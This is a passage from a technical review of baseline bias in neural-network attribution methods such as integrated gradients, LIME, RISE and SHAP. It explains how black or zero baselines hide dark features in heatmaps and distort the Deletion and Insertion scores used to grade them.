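On a linear model, all six methods give the same answer when the baseline is zero. Let the model be $f = c + \sum_i a_i x_i$. Occlusion replaces $x_i$ with its baseline value $x'_i$, which changes only the term for feature $i$, so the feature's credit is $a_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The Shapley average is the same because switching the feature on makes the same difference whatever else is present. Integrated gradients multiplies $x_i - x'_i$ by the average slope, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by its rebuilt slope. Both slopes are $a_i$, so these methods also give the same credit. Gradient times input gives $a_i x_i$, which matches the others when $x'_i = 0$.

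The dog-and-grass model from the previous section is linear, with $f = 3 - 3d + g$, so with a black baseline each of these methods gives the dog −0.15 and the grass 0.80. ε-LRP reaches these values by starting with the full score of 3.65 and assigning 3 of it to the constant term, which belongs to no pixel.

Agreement among several heatmaps is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A user who runs integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion with the same black baseline, and sees the dog missing from all three maps, may have run nearly the same calculation three times. For example, Ancona and colleagues report that the methods became equivalent on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network behaved almost linearly.

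When features interact, the methods can disagree even about which way distance counts. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. They give the credits for integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and those for occlusion follow from its definition:

| Method | Credit for $x_1 = 1$ | Credit for $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
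| Baseline Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

Along the straight line from the baseline, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. This favours the feature nearer the baseline, which is the opposite of the graded form. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly because each feature is the second of the pair to be added in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

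### RISE: an average score instead of zero

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the average output over masked pictures that keep it:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big].$$

Here $M$ is a random mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel, so a zero in the mask sets that pixel to zero. The formula does not subtract the output without the pixel, which changes how a black pixel is treated.

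Suppose that the mask keeps each pixel independently with probability $p$, and that zero is black. If $x_i = 0$, then $x_i M_i = 0$ whether the mask keeps the pixel or not, and the output doesn't depend on $M_i$. Restricting the average to masks with $M_i = 1$ changes nothing, so $S_i$ is simply the average output over all masked pictures. For any other pixel,

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M)] + (1 - p)\, \psi_i,$$

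where $\psi_i$ is the average output with the pixel minus the average output without it. At $p = 0.5$ this $\psi_i$ is the Banzhaf value, a connection that Covert and colleagues point out.

So a black pixel falls in the middle of the scale, above pixels that lower the score and below pixels that raise it. If we treat the dog and the grass as one feature each, with $p = 0.5$, the average output is 3.325, the dog scores 3.25 and the grass 3.725. The ranking is the same as under occlusion, but the dog no longer seems to get almost no credit. A RISE heatmap doesn't mark the average, so a reader can't tell which scores carry information.

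The masks that Petsiuk and colleagues actually use are smooth, and this makes things murkier. They draw a small grid of ones and zeros, enlarge it to somewhat more than the size of the picture by blending neighbouring cells, and crop it at a random offset. They give two reasons. Masking pixels independently can swing a network's score through tiny changes in the picture, and it leaves far too many possible masks to sample well. The score is then a weighted average of the masks:

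$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M] \cdot n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} f\big(x \odot M^{(m)}\big)\, M^{(m)}_i.$$

With smooth masks, neighbouring pixels are mostly kept or removed together. An 8-by-8 grid on a 224-pixel picture, for instance, has cells 28 pixels wide. The mask's value at a black pixel still has no effect on the picture, but it rises and falls with the mask's values at nearby pixels. If those pixels raise the network's score, the black pixel's importance score rises too. A dark patch beside something bright and influential therefore gets credit for that thing's effect, whether or not the network uses the patch. The score of a pixel deep inside a large black area stays at the average because it has no such neighbours.

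This bias makes one of the pictures in Petsiuk and colleagues' paper hard to interpret. A network has labelled a photograph of several sheep partly as "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlights the black sheep, so dark objects can get credit from RISE. But the sheep's fleece may have enough texture for masking to make a difference, or some of the credit may come from the brighter surroundings. The baseline also may not have been black. The paper describes dimming pixel intensities to zero, but if the program applies the masks after ImageNet normalisation, zero is mid-grey, which is far from the black of the sheep.

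### LIME: a penalty on flat areas

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default procedure for images:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar colour and brightness. There are typically around 100.
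2. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the picture. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of being filled in.
3. The network scores every copy.
4. A weighted regression predicts the score from which superpixels are intact. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the credit of superpixel $j$.

In symbols, let $y_m$ be the score of copy $m$, and let $z_{mj}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is intact in that copy and 0 if not. LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

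$$\sum_m \pi_m \Big(y_m - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{mj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

The second term discourages large coefficients but has little effect with this many copies. The weight $\pi_m$ is larger for copies closer to the original. For a copy with a fraction $t$ of its superpixels filled in, the weight is $\exp\!\big(-(1 - \sqrt{1 - t})^2 / 2\nu^2\big)$, with $\nu = 0.25$ by default. A copy with half its superpixels filled in therefore counts about half as much as the original.

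Garreau and Mardaoui say that by default LIME fills each removed superpixel with its own mean colour, and that the user can choose a single colour such as black instead. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes the same default and option. But Covert and colleagues classify LIME's fill as a value that the user sets, such as grey, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes LIME as greying out superpixels. A LIME heatmap published without its settings could have used any of these fills.

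Garreau and Mardaoui derive what the coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. The formula is complicated in general, but if $\nu$ is very large, so that all copies count equally, it reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

This is the average output with the superpixel intact minus the average with it filled in, the Banzhaf value once more. If the fill is identical to the original superpixel, the two averages coincide and $\beta_j$ is zero. Garreau and Mardaoui note the graded version themselves: an important superpixel could score near zero when the fill resembles it. (With the default weights, interactions among the *other* superpixels can leave a small nonzero coefficient even on a superpixel that the filling doesn't change at all.)

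LIME's default fill therefore puts flat areas at a disadvantage, rather than any particular colour. A smooth black flank and a smooth white wall both look much the same after LIME replaces them with their own averages, so both get little credit, while a patch of fur or gravel loses its texture and can get a lot. LIME's first step makes this worse, because quickshift is designed to group pixels of similar colour, and these groups change least when filled with their average. In the dog-and-grass model, where each region has a single brightness, the fill changes nothing and both coefficients are exactly zero.

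Choosing a black fill brings back the usual penalty on dark areas, sometimes in a harsher form. Garreau and Mardaoui study a simple detector that outputs 1 when every pixel in some shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They predict that with a black fill, if the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is a sensible explanation. Their runs on a handwritten digit matched this prediction.

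Suppose the detector is reversed, so that it outputs 1 when every pixel in the shape is *darker* than the threshold. On a picture that contains the dark shape, blacking out superpixels can never switch it off. All 1,000 copies score 1, so every coefficient is zero and the explanation is blank. This happens even if the shape's pixels are far from black, as long as they are below the threshold. The default fill causes a milder version of this problem with the original detector, because filling a superpixel whose mean brightness is above the threshold doesn't switch the detector off.

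Changing the colour may not be enough to fix this. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested eight fixed fill rules on a photograph of a band-aid, including the superpixel's own mean, the mean of its neighbours, the mean of the whole picture, and black. None of them ranked the band-aid first. The photograph was chosen because default LIME fails on it, so this one result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. The paper attributes the failures to fills that resemble what they cover and to superpixels whose outlines reveal their content whatever the fill colour.

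Although LIME is designed differently from the gradient methods, it can give similar results. Garreau and Mardaoui found in experiments that, for sufficiently smooth models, a superpixel's LIME coefficient is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Switching between LIME and integrated gradients while keeping a black fill is therefore unlikely to highlight a dark dog that the first method missed.

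### SHAP: whatever the background contains

SHAP is a family of tools that estimate Shapley values, and its name doesn't settle the fill colour either. Covert and colleagues report that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, by default replaces missing features with values drawn from data and averages the outputs. The value of a set of features is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

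where $x_S$ stands for the features in $S$ at their actual values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features, taken from a random example.

If SHAP's background data consist of one all-black picture, its average has a single term and equals the baseline Shapley value with a black baseline. Theorem A.3 then applies, so black pixels get zero. With a varied set of pictures, the proof holds only for a pixel that matches all of them, so the exact form of the bias rarely applies, though Hsieh and colleagues expect some of the graded form to remain. The background data therefore matter as much for SHAP on images as the fill colour does for the other methods.

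### Why the plain gradient escapes, and why people left it

The simplest way to assign credit is to use the slope, $\phi_i = \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. The slope doesn't depend on a baseline or on the pixel's distance from one, so a black pixel gets credit according to how sensitive the model is to it. In the dog-and-grass model, the slopes are −3 for the dog and 1 for the grass, regardless of their brightness. Saliency maps, an early method, plot the absolute value of the slope, so they would rank the dog first.

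The price is that a slope describes only tiny changes around the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues show how badly that can go wrong with a network of one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the input is responsible for the entire output, but the output is saturated, meaning that small changes in the input don't affect it. The slope is therefore zero, and the plain gradient gives the input no credit. Integrated gradients gives the correct credit of 1 because half of its path from 0 to 2 lies on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.5 over a distance of 2. Occlusion and DeepLIFT also give 1.

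A similar effect occurs because a trained classifier's score rises early and then flattens, as described in the previous section. Slopes at full brightness can therefore be small even for the pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues say that in practice this makes gradients focus on irrelevant features, and they show a photograph of a fireboat as an example.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" introduced a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get nonzero credit. Plain gradients fail this test. Integrated gradients passes it because completeness makes the credits sum to the difference in output, and only the feature that differs can receive credit. But the requirement doesn't protect features that match the baseline, such as a black pixel under a black baseline,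 which is where baseline bias distorts the explanation.

Comparing the picture with a distant baseline avoids saturation, but it also causes the bias. The method needs a distant baseline to get past the range where the model's output barely changes. But a feature already at its baseline value, such as a black pixel when the baseline is black, doesn't change in the comparison, so it gets no credit.

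In the one-unit example, gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0, so it misses saturated features just as the plain gradient does. It also gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero. On ReLU networks, the ε form of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, so it has both faults, even though Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with the methods that use a baseline to deal with saturation.

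## How strong the bias is in trained networks

How much credit a nearly black pixel loses under a black baseline depends on the slopes the network has learned, so researchers have to measure the loss. But a dark object can be missing from a heatmap either because the baseline hid it or because the network made little use of it. To tell which, an experimenter has to know what the network relies on, and most of the studies below only assume this.

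### Credit sorted by brightness

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, came closest to measuring the bias directly. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 75.56 per cent of the test pictures correctly. They then explained its predictions both with DeepLIFT, using a single all-black baseline, and with their extension of DeepLIFT, which averages the credits over many baselines, here 1,000 random training images.

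To relate credit to brightness, they converted each explained picture to greyscale and sorted its pixels into ten bins of equal width, from black to white. For each bin they counted the pixels and added up the absolute credit. If credit were unrelated to brightness, a bin with 40 per cent of the pixels would get roughly 40 per cent of the credit.

With the black baseline, the dark bins held many of the pixels but got little of the credit. With the 1,000 training images as the baseline, they got a large amount. Chen and colleagues show this in charts and give no figures for the bins, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They found the same pattern for integrated gradients and for IME, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling. These methods often do nearly the same calculation, so their agreement adds less evidence than testing a second network would have.

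According to its 2021 preprint, the study also used only three pictures, of a plane, a horse and an ostrich, all chosen because the object was black. Three pictures chosen this way can show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in an average photograph. Chen and colleagues also assume that the network relied on the black object, but a network might well recognise a plane partly by the sky around it.

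The comparison between the two baselines doesn't need that assumption. Both runs explain the same network and the same pictures, so any shift in credit must come from the baselines. But the comparison can't show which set of credits is closer to the truth. The training-image baseline isn't neutral either, because most pixels in those images are well above black, so it favours black pixels for being far from the baseline.

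Chen and colleagues binned only the final credits, so their results don't show whether dark pixels received low credit only because of their small distance from the baseline or also because the network responded less to them. Binning the accumulated gradients separately from the distance would show which. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) makes this split for integrated gradients.

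### Black squares that had to matter

In 2020, Lennart Brocki and Neo Christopher Chung built a test in which they knew what the network relied on. For *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, they added a black square to a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network with three convolutional layers to tell the two halves apart. It was right on 99.8 per cent of the test pictures. Because the photographs with squares were chosen at random, only the square could have helped the network do better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

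Brocki and Chung explained this network with Rectified Gradients. The method passes gradients back from the output, discards contributions below a threshold at each layer, then multiplies the result by the pixel values. Every pixel inside the squares got a score of exactly zero. When they left out the final multiplication, the map highlighted the squares.

The final multiplication guarantees those zeros. The test shows that the missing pixels mattered, and that the network's slopes there were large enough to register before the multiplication erased them. It provides little evidence about the graded form, since the squares were uniformly black. It also doesn't settle how much credit each pixel deserved. The network may have recognised a square by its edges, which exist only by contrast with the brighter pixels just outside, so some credit outside the square would be fair. But a map that is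 blank over the whole square omits the only feature that separates the two classes.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues describe another experiment with a known answer, but they use it to warn against judging heatmaps by eye. They added a patch to the top left corner of handwritten digit images, with brightness $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, so that the patch reveals the label. A network trained on these images was over 99 per cent accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. A plain edge detector, which does not use the network, produces a convincing heatmap by tracing the digit, while expected gradients correctly highlights the corner, even though the result looks odd.

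The same data could measure baseline bias. The formula makes the corner patch black (brightness 0) for the digit 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would have to give it zero credit even if the network used its darkness to predict the label. The brightness is about 28 for the digit 1, about 57 for 2, and so on up to 255 for 9. Comparing the patch's credit with how much the network relies on it for each digit would show how the bias changes as the patch goes from black to white.

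### Sunglasses, grey owls and killer whales

Researchers rarely know for certain which parts of a real photograph a network uses. Brocki and Chung tried Rectified Gradients on photographs of faces, using a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. Such a network has no classes to explain, so they scored the concept "eyeglasses" by how closely a face's code matched a code representing glasses. On faces with sunglasses, the map highlighted the area around the glasses but not the dark glasses themselves. Without the final multiplication, the glasses got much higher scores.

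They also plotted each pixel's score against its brightness and found that scores shrank towards zero as pixels approached black. This is evidence for the graded form of the bias, at least for Rectified Gradients. Unlike with the black squares, we can only assume that the dark lenses mattered to the score, though the assumption is reasonable.

Their third test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, with pixel values rescaled from the usual 0 to 255 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5. Zero was then a mid-grey, 127.5 on the original scale. Scores fell sharply for pixels near that grey, and the maps did poorly on great grey owls, which are roughly that colour. Brocki and Chung picked the owls for their colour, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does help identify the cause. Rescaling should move the low scores from black to grey if the method multiplies by pixel value, but not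 if networks simply make little use of dark areas.

Several of the better-known examples illustrate the bias without measuring it. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues explained how an image classifier called Inception V4 classified four photographs, including the one of a killer whale whose black parts are missing from its heatmap. Their article also has an interactive figure in which readers can choose a baseline colour and see pixels of that colour drop out of the heatmap. This is more persuasive than a single heatmap because only the baseline changes.

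*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues) shows similar maps for the same type of network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves black areas blank, while expected gradients can highlight them. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) uses photographs with altered brightness or saturation. Its black-baseline maps miss the hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

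None of this work counts how often dark objects go missing from the heatmaps, and in each case the viewer has to assume that the network used the missing part. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that four pictures are too few to judge by, and that nobody knows what an accurate network's heatmap should look like, since networks with similar accuracy can have very different heatmaps.

### Comparing whole baselines on photographs

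Later studies put numbers on the choice of baseline, though they don't sort the results by pixel brightness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, explained 500 ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-18 classifier, with three baselines and three versions of integrated gradients. They graded the maps by DiffID, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, for which higher is better:

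| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The zero baseline was probably black, because if the zeros had been set after ImageNet normalisation, they would have been the mean colour and the first two columns would match.

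For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the zero (black) baseline with a blurred copy of the picture nearly doubles the DiffID score, and black scores the lowest of all the baselines. Baseline bias could be part of the reason, but the experiment can't isolate it. A path that starts at black may also pass through more erratic gradients, and DiffID itself depends on overwriting pixels. Like most such scores, it can be computed without knowing what the network relies on, but it assumes that the altered pictures reveal this.

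The other two methods change the path from baseline to picture. Guided integrated gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest slopes. The spectral version, which Kim and colleagues propose, adds the broad structure of the picture before its fine detail. Its score varies least, perhaps partly because of how it builds the path. Unlike a straight path, this path can brighten a black pixel and then darken it again. Suppose a picture has four pixels, three white and one black in the bottom right corner. Its broadest component adds some brightness to all four, so the black pixel rises to about 0.4 before the finer detail brings it back to 0. The pixel can receive credit along the way, so the exact form of the bias no longer holds. That credit may not reflect the network's use of the black pixel.

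### Medical images

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, ran a more direct comparison of black and white. They scaled medical images to values between 0 and 1 and explained classifiers by integrated gradients, with baselines that included all zeros and all ones. The images were chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the oesophagus. Each test image came with an outline of the diseased region. Geiger and colleagues measured how well the credit picked out this region (the area under a precision-recall curve, for which higher is better) and how much of the credit fell outside it:

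| Images | Match with outline, black baseline | Match with outline, white baseline | Credit outside, black baseline | Credit outside, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manometry | 0.19 | 0.15 | 85% | 88% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.12 | 0.15 | 92% | 90% |
| Brain MRI | 0.39 | 0.21 | 65% | 84% |

The choice matters most for the MRI scans, where black does far better than white. Baseline bias would predict this if the lesions are bright. The gaps are small for the other two kinds of image. In the manometry recordings, disease can appear as low values where muscle contractions are missing. Geiger and colleagues warn that a black baseline can then match the diseased region and suppress its credit. By that reasoning, white should have done better, but black did slightly better. An all-white recording looks nothing like a real one, which may have hurt the white baseline more than its distance from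 the low values helped.

Another possibility is that the classifiers relied less on the outlined regions than is assumed in the scoring. Geiger and colleagues tested this by deleting all credit outside the outline from the black-baseline map. If the prediction depended mainly on the outlined region, overwriting pixels in this map's order should have lowered the classifier's confidence quickly. It didn't in any of the three data sets. They could not tell whether the classifiers were using information from outside the outline or whether the altered images made the classifiers unreliable. The table is therefore better evidence of how closely a map matches the outlines than of how closely it matches what the classifier used.

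### Baselines inside the network

Zero may do less harm as a baseline when the features are activations inside the network. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) explains image classifiers in terms of concepts rather than pixels by applying integrated gradients to feature maps, the grids of numbers that an inner layer produces. An appendix compares the usual zero baseline with the dataset mean and with random noise. Across several network architectures, replacing zero with either alternative changed the credits little and left the ranking of images by a concept's credit much the same. The differences were somewhat larger in deeper layers, especially with noise.

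This suggests that not every zero baseline distorts an explanation as badly as a black one can. A likely reason is that in a layer ending with ReLU, a unit at zero has usually not detected the pattern it responds to, so zero is closer to real absence there than black is in a photograph. The exact form of the bias still applies, so a unit with zero activation gets zero credit. The comparison is also coarse because it uses a concept's credit for a whole image, and individual positions in a feature map could gain and lose credit without changing the total much.

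### Tables of data

The exact form of the bias is easy to see in tabular data, where features have names. Chen and colleagues explained a network's predictions of whether participants in a United States health survey would die within fifteen years. For a 74-year-old man, age and gender got much of the credit when the baselines were 1,000 random participants. When the baselines were 1,000 men over 60, gender got no credit because every baseline matched his, while age got less and physical activity got much more.

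Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients, which uses many baselines, with integrated gradients, which uses one, on a synthetic table of 60 features, some strongly correlated. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of 18 tests that mask features according to the credit each method gave them, but only by about 0.1 to 7 per cent.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison, testing six kinds of baseline with KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. They used five real data sets, which covered human movement, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. The smallest had 1,993 rows, and the widest had 561 features. They graded the results by replacing the features given the most credit with random noise and recording how far the classifier's F1 score fell.

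The choice of baseline often had a large effect, but no baseline was best everywhere. A constant value, a blurred copy of the row being explained, noise centred on the actual values, and values drawn from the training data all did reasonably well. Drawing each value at random from the feature's whole range, or using values as far as possible from the row, often did little better than a random control.

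That last result counts against the view that closeness to the baseline is the main problem, since the farthest baseline avoids it. Haug and colleagues suggest that such a baseline may be an outlier that doesn't represent the data. In these tables, an unrealistic baseline may have done more damage than one that happened to match some of the features.

The constant baseline used by Haug and colleagues also isn't comparable to black. They rescaled each continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a zero baseline represents an average value, and features with values near the average lose credit. For categorical features, they numbered the categories, so with a zero baseline, whichever category is numbered 0 gets no credit. Renumbering the categories would shift this disadvantage to another category.

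## The same bias in the tests that grade explanations

Researchers seldom know which parts of a photograph a network relies on, so they usually grade a heatmap with a test that doesn't require this knowledge. The most common tests overwrite the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. These tests must replace the pixels with a baseline value, so baseline bias can distort the grade as well as the explanation. This also affects some of the evidence in the previous section, because Kim and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare baselines on photographs.

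### How the Deletion and Insertion scores work

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the Deletion and Insertion scores in the same paper as RISE. Most earlier evaluations had compared heatmaps with regions that people drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that such drawings can't establish what actually caused the network's decision. Their Deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by credit, highest first.
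2. Overwrite the top-ranked pixels with a baseline value and record the model's output for the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the picture remains.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels overwritten, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area means the output fell early, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of baseline values and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. If the output is a probability and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, both scores lie between 0 and 1.

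Studies run these tests differently. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that the two scores can use different baselines, and that some studies stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes Deletion under an older name, pixel flipping, and refers to the baseline in its definition only as a "placeholder value".

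An evaluation can therefore involve two baselines, one in the explanation method and one in the test. When Deletion and Insertion use the same baseline, restoring pixels from the top of a ranking produces the same pictures as deleting them from the bottom, in reverse order, so the Insertion score of a ranking equals the Deletion score of the reversed ranking.

### Why a black pixel can't improve either score

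Hsieh and colleagues prove that the exact form of the bias applies to both scores. Let $S$ be the set of features that an explanation ranks highest, and $\bar S$ the remaining features. One point on each curve is

$$\mathrm{DEL}(S) = f(x_{\setminus S}), \qquad \mathrm{INS}(S) = f(x_{\setminus \bar S}).$$

**Theorem A.4.** If $x_i = x'_i$ and $i$ is not in $S$, then $\mathrm{DEL}(S \cup \{i\}) = \mathrm{DEL}(S)$ and $\mathrm{INS}(S \cup \{i\}) = \mathrm{INS}(S)$.

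*Proof.* Overwriting a feature that already has its baseline value makes no difference to the input, whichever other features the test overwrites. Both sides of each equation are therefore the model's output for the same input.

Adding a black pixel to the top-ranked set therefore gains nothing when the test's baseline is black. Ranking it highly usually worsens scores based on the area under the whole curve. Wherever the pixel is ranked, it produces a flat step in the curve, so the output at that point is added to the area again. This step harms the Deletion score least where the output is lowest and helps the Insertion score most where the output is highest, and both points are usually at the end of the ranking.

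Suppose the dog in the dog-and-grass model is completely black, so the score for "dog" is 3.8. If the test blacks out the grass first, the outputs are 3.8, 3 and 3, and the area is 6.4 with steps of width 1. If it blacks out the dog first, the outputs are 3.8, 3.8 and 3, and the area is 7.2. An explanation that ranks the dog first therefore gets the higher, and worse, Deletion score, although the model is three times as sensitive to the dog.

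The penalty can be large in a photograph. If a perfectly black dog fills 30 per cent of the picture and an explanation ranks all of the dog's pixels first, the Deletion curve stays flat until those pixels have been deleted. With an initial probability of 0.9, the score can't be lower than 0.27. For comparison, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which deletes pixels by setting them to black, reports average Deletion scores between 0.014 and 0.086 for seven methods on ImageNet. The penalty would be smaller for a real black dog, because few pixels in its coat are exactly black.

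### Grading the dog and the grass

With the original values, a dog at brightness 0.05 and grass at 0.8, neither region matches the test's baseline exactly. There are only two possible rankings, and the Deletion test grades them like this:

| Test's baseline | Removed first | Output at start | After one removal | After both | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Grass | 3.65 | 2.85 | 3 | 6.175 |
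| Black | Dog | 3.65 | 3.80 | 3 | 7.125 |
| White | Grass | 3.65 | 3.85 | 1 | 6.175 |
| White | Dog | 3.65 | 0.80 | 1 | 3.125 |

The explanation that puts the grass first scores better with a black baseline, while the one that puts the dog first scores better with a white baseline, and by a wider margin. Insertion ranks the explanations the same way, since with only two features it swaps the scores within each pair.

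For a general baseline value $b$, the dog-first ranking scores $7.125 - 4b$. The grass-first ranking scores 6.175 at every baseline, which is particular to this model's slopes. The two scores are equal at $b = 0.2375$, where the order of the occlusion credits for the dog and the grass also reverses. The test result and the explanation reverse at the same brightness because both measure the effect of replacing the dog and the grass with the same values.

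### Moving the test's baseline on handwritten digits

Hsieh and colleagues graded several explanation methods by overwriting pixels with random values, and integrated gradients and SHAP did worse than expected. Both methods used a baseline of zero, so the researchers suspected that the mismatch between this baseline and the test's random values had lowered the scores. To check, they repeated the test with five fixed baselines from 0 to 1.

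The first model was a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. Its pixels ran from 0 to 1, so zero was black for the methods and the test alike. The scores are averages over 100 digits. They cover the part of the curve from 5 to 45 per cent of the pixels, and they aren't on the 0-to-1 scale. These are the Deletion scores, for which lower is better:

| Method | 0 (black) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (white) |
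|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, zero baseline | 66.36 | 115.88 | 271.11 | 481.67 | 647.68 |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | 119.91 | 204.75 | 424.66 | 712.46 | 956.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 134.64 | 133.06 | 258.50 | 305.38 | 372.18 |
| Expected gradients | 138.57 | 161.28 | 195.47 | 250.57 | 310.50 |
| Plain gradient | 214.81 | 162.24 | 209.83 | 305.17 | 364.01 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 840.78 | 354.05 | 90.50 | 89.38 | 101.31 |
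| Random ranking | 453.01 | 426.21 | 392.69 | 451.18 | 495.91 |

Of the nine rankings that Hsieh and colleagues compared, SHAP scores best when the test's baseline is black but worse than a random ranking when it is white. Changing the baseline from black to white also moves occlusion from second place to last. The counterfactual explanation, which looks for a small change to the picture that would alter the prediction, moves from last place to first.

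Most of this is explained by the digits being white on a black background. With a black baseline, SHAP and occlusion can give credit only to the pen strokes, because the background is already black. A test that turns the top-ranked pixels white then changes very little, because the strokes are already white, and the output stays high. A random ranking changes the image more because it includes background pixels. The counterfactual explanation probably ranks many background pixels highly, and turning those white can make one digit look like another.

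The Insertion score of integrated gradients, where higher is better, also depends on the test's baseline. It falls from 802.57 with a black baseline to 206.54 with a white one. Most rankings score lower with white, including the random one, which falls from 120.65 to 81.44. But integrated gradients falls much more, from 6.7 times the random score to 2.5 times. Only the counterfactual explanation improves, from 81.59 to 229.02.

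Hsieh and colleagues describe expected gradients as much more stable, and its Deletion rank hardly moves, but its score more than doubles between black and white. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, also gets worse towards white. Only part of the change in any row can therefore come from a mismatch between two baselines. The reversals in rank are better evidence of a mismatch, since a change that worsened every method's score equally wouldn't alter their order.

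### Photographs and word vectors

The pattern is much weaker on ImageNet, where Hsieh and colleagues explained a pre-trained ResNet:

| Ranking and score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Insertion | 214.85 | 329.24 | 343.77 | 217.26 | 136.10 |
| Random ranking, Insertion | 69.57 | 103.63 | 129.65 | 87.38 | 59.23 |
| SHAP, Deletion | 181.11 | 328.50 | 345.84 | 279.51 | 207.57 |
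| Random ranking, Deletion | 312.66 | 516.56 | 546.30 | 402.97 | 217.39 |

Integrated gradients gets its best Insertion score with a baseline of 0.5, not 0. SHAP has the lowest Deletion score at a baseline of 0 and still ranks third of nine at 1, where it ranked seventh on the digits. Relative to the random ranking, however, both methods do worse at 1 than at 0. Integrated gradients' Insertion score falls from 3.1 to 2.3 times the random score, and SHAP's Deletion score rises from 58 to 95 per cent of the random score.

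One likely reason for the weaker pattern is that zero no longer means black. The network's inputs went through the usual ImageNet normalisation, which makes zero the average colour. Hsieh and colleagues don't state whether they set the test's values before or after this step. If they set them afterwards, 0 is the average colour and 1 is only a light grey (about 0.71 in red, 0.68 in green and 0.63 in blue on the original scale), so the test's baseline would never move far from the methods' baseline. If they set them beforehand, the test runs from black to white, but the average colour is close to the middle of that range, so the best match would be near 0.5.

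The peaks at 0.5 are weak evidence for the second reading, because the random ranking also has its highest Insertion score there. A mid-grey may disturb the network less than black or white does, which would raise both scores for almost any ranking. The steady decline relative to random fits the first reading slightly better.

Nearly every pixel of a handwritten digit is close to black or white, so a test that replaces pixels with either colour leaves a large part of the picture almost unchanged. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so few of their pixels match any one baseline.

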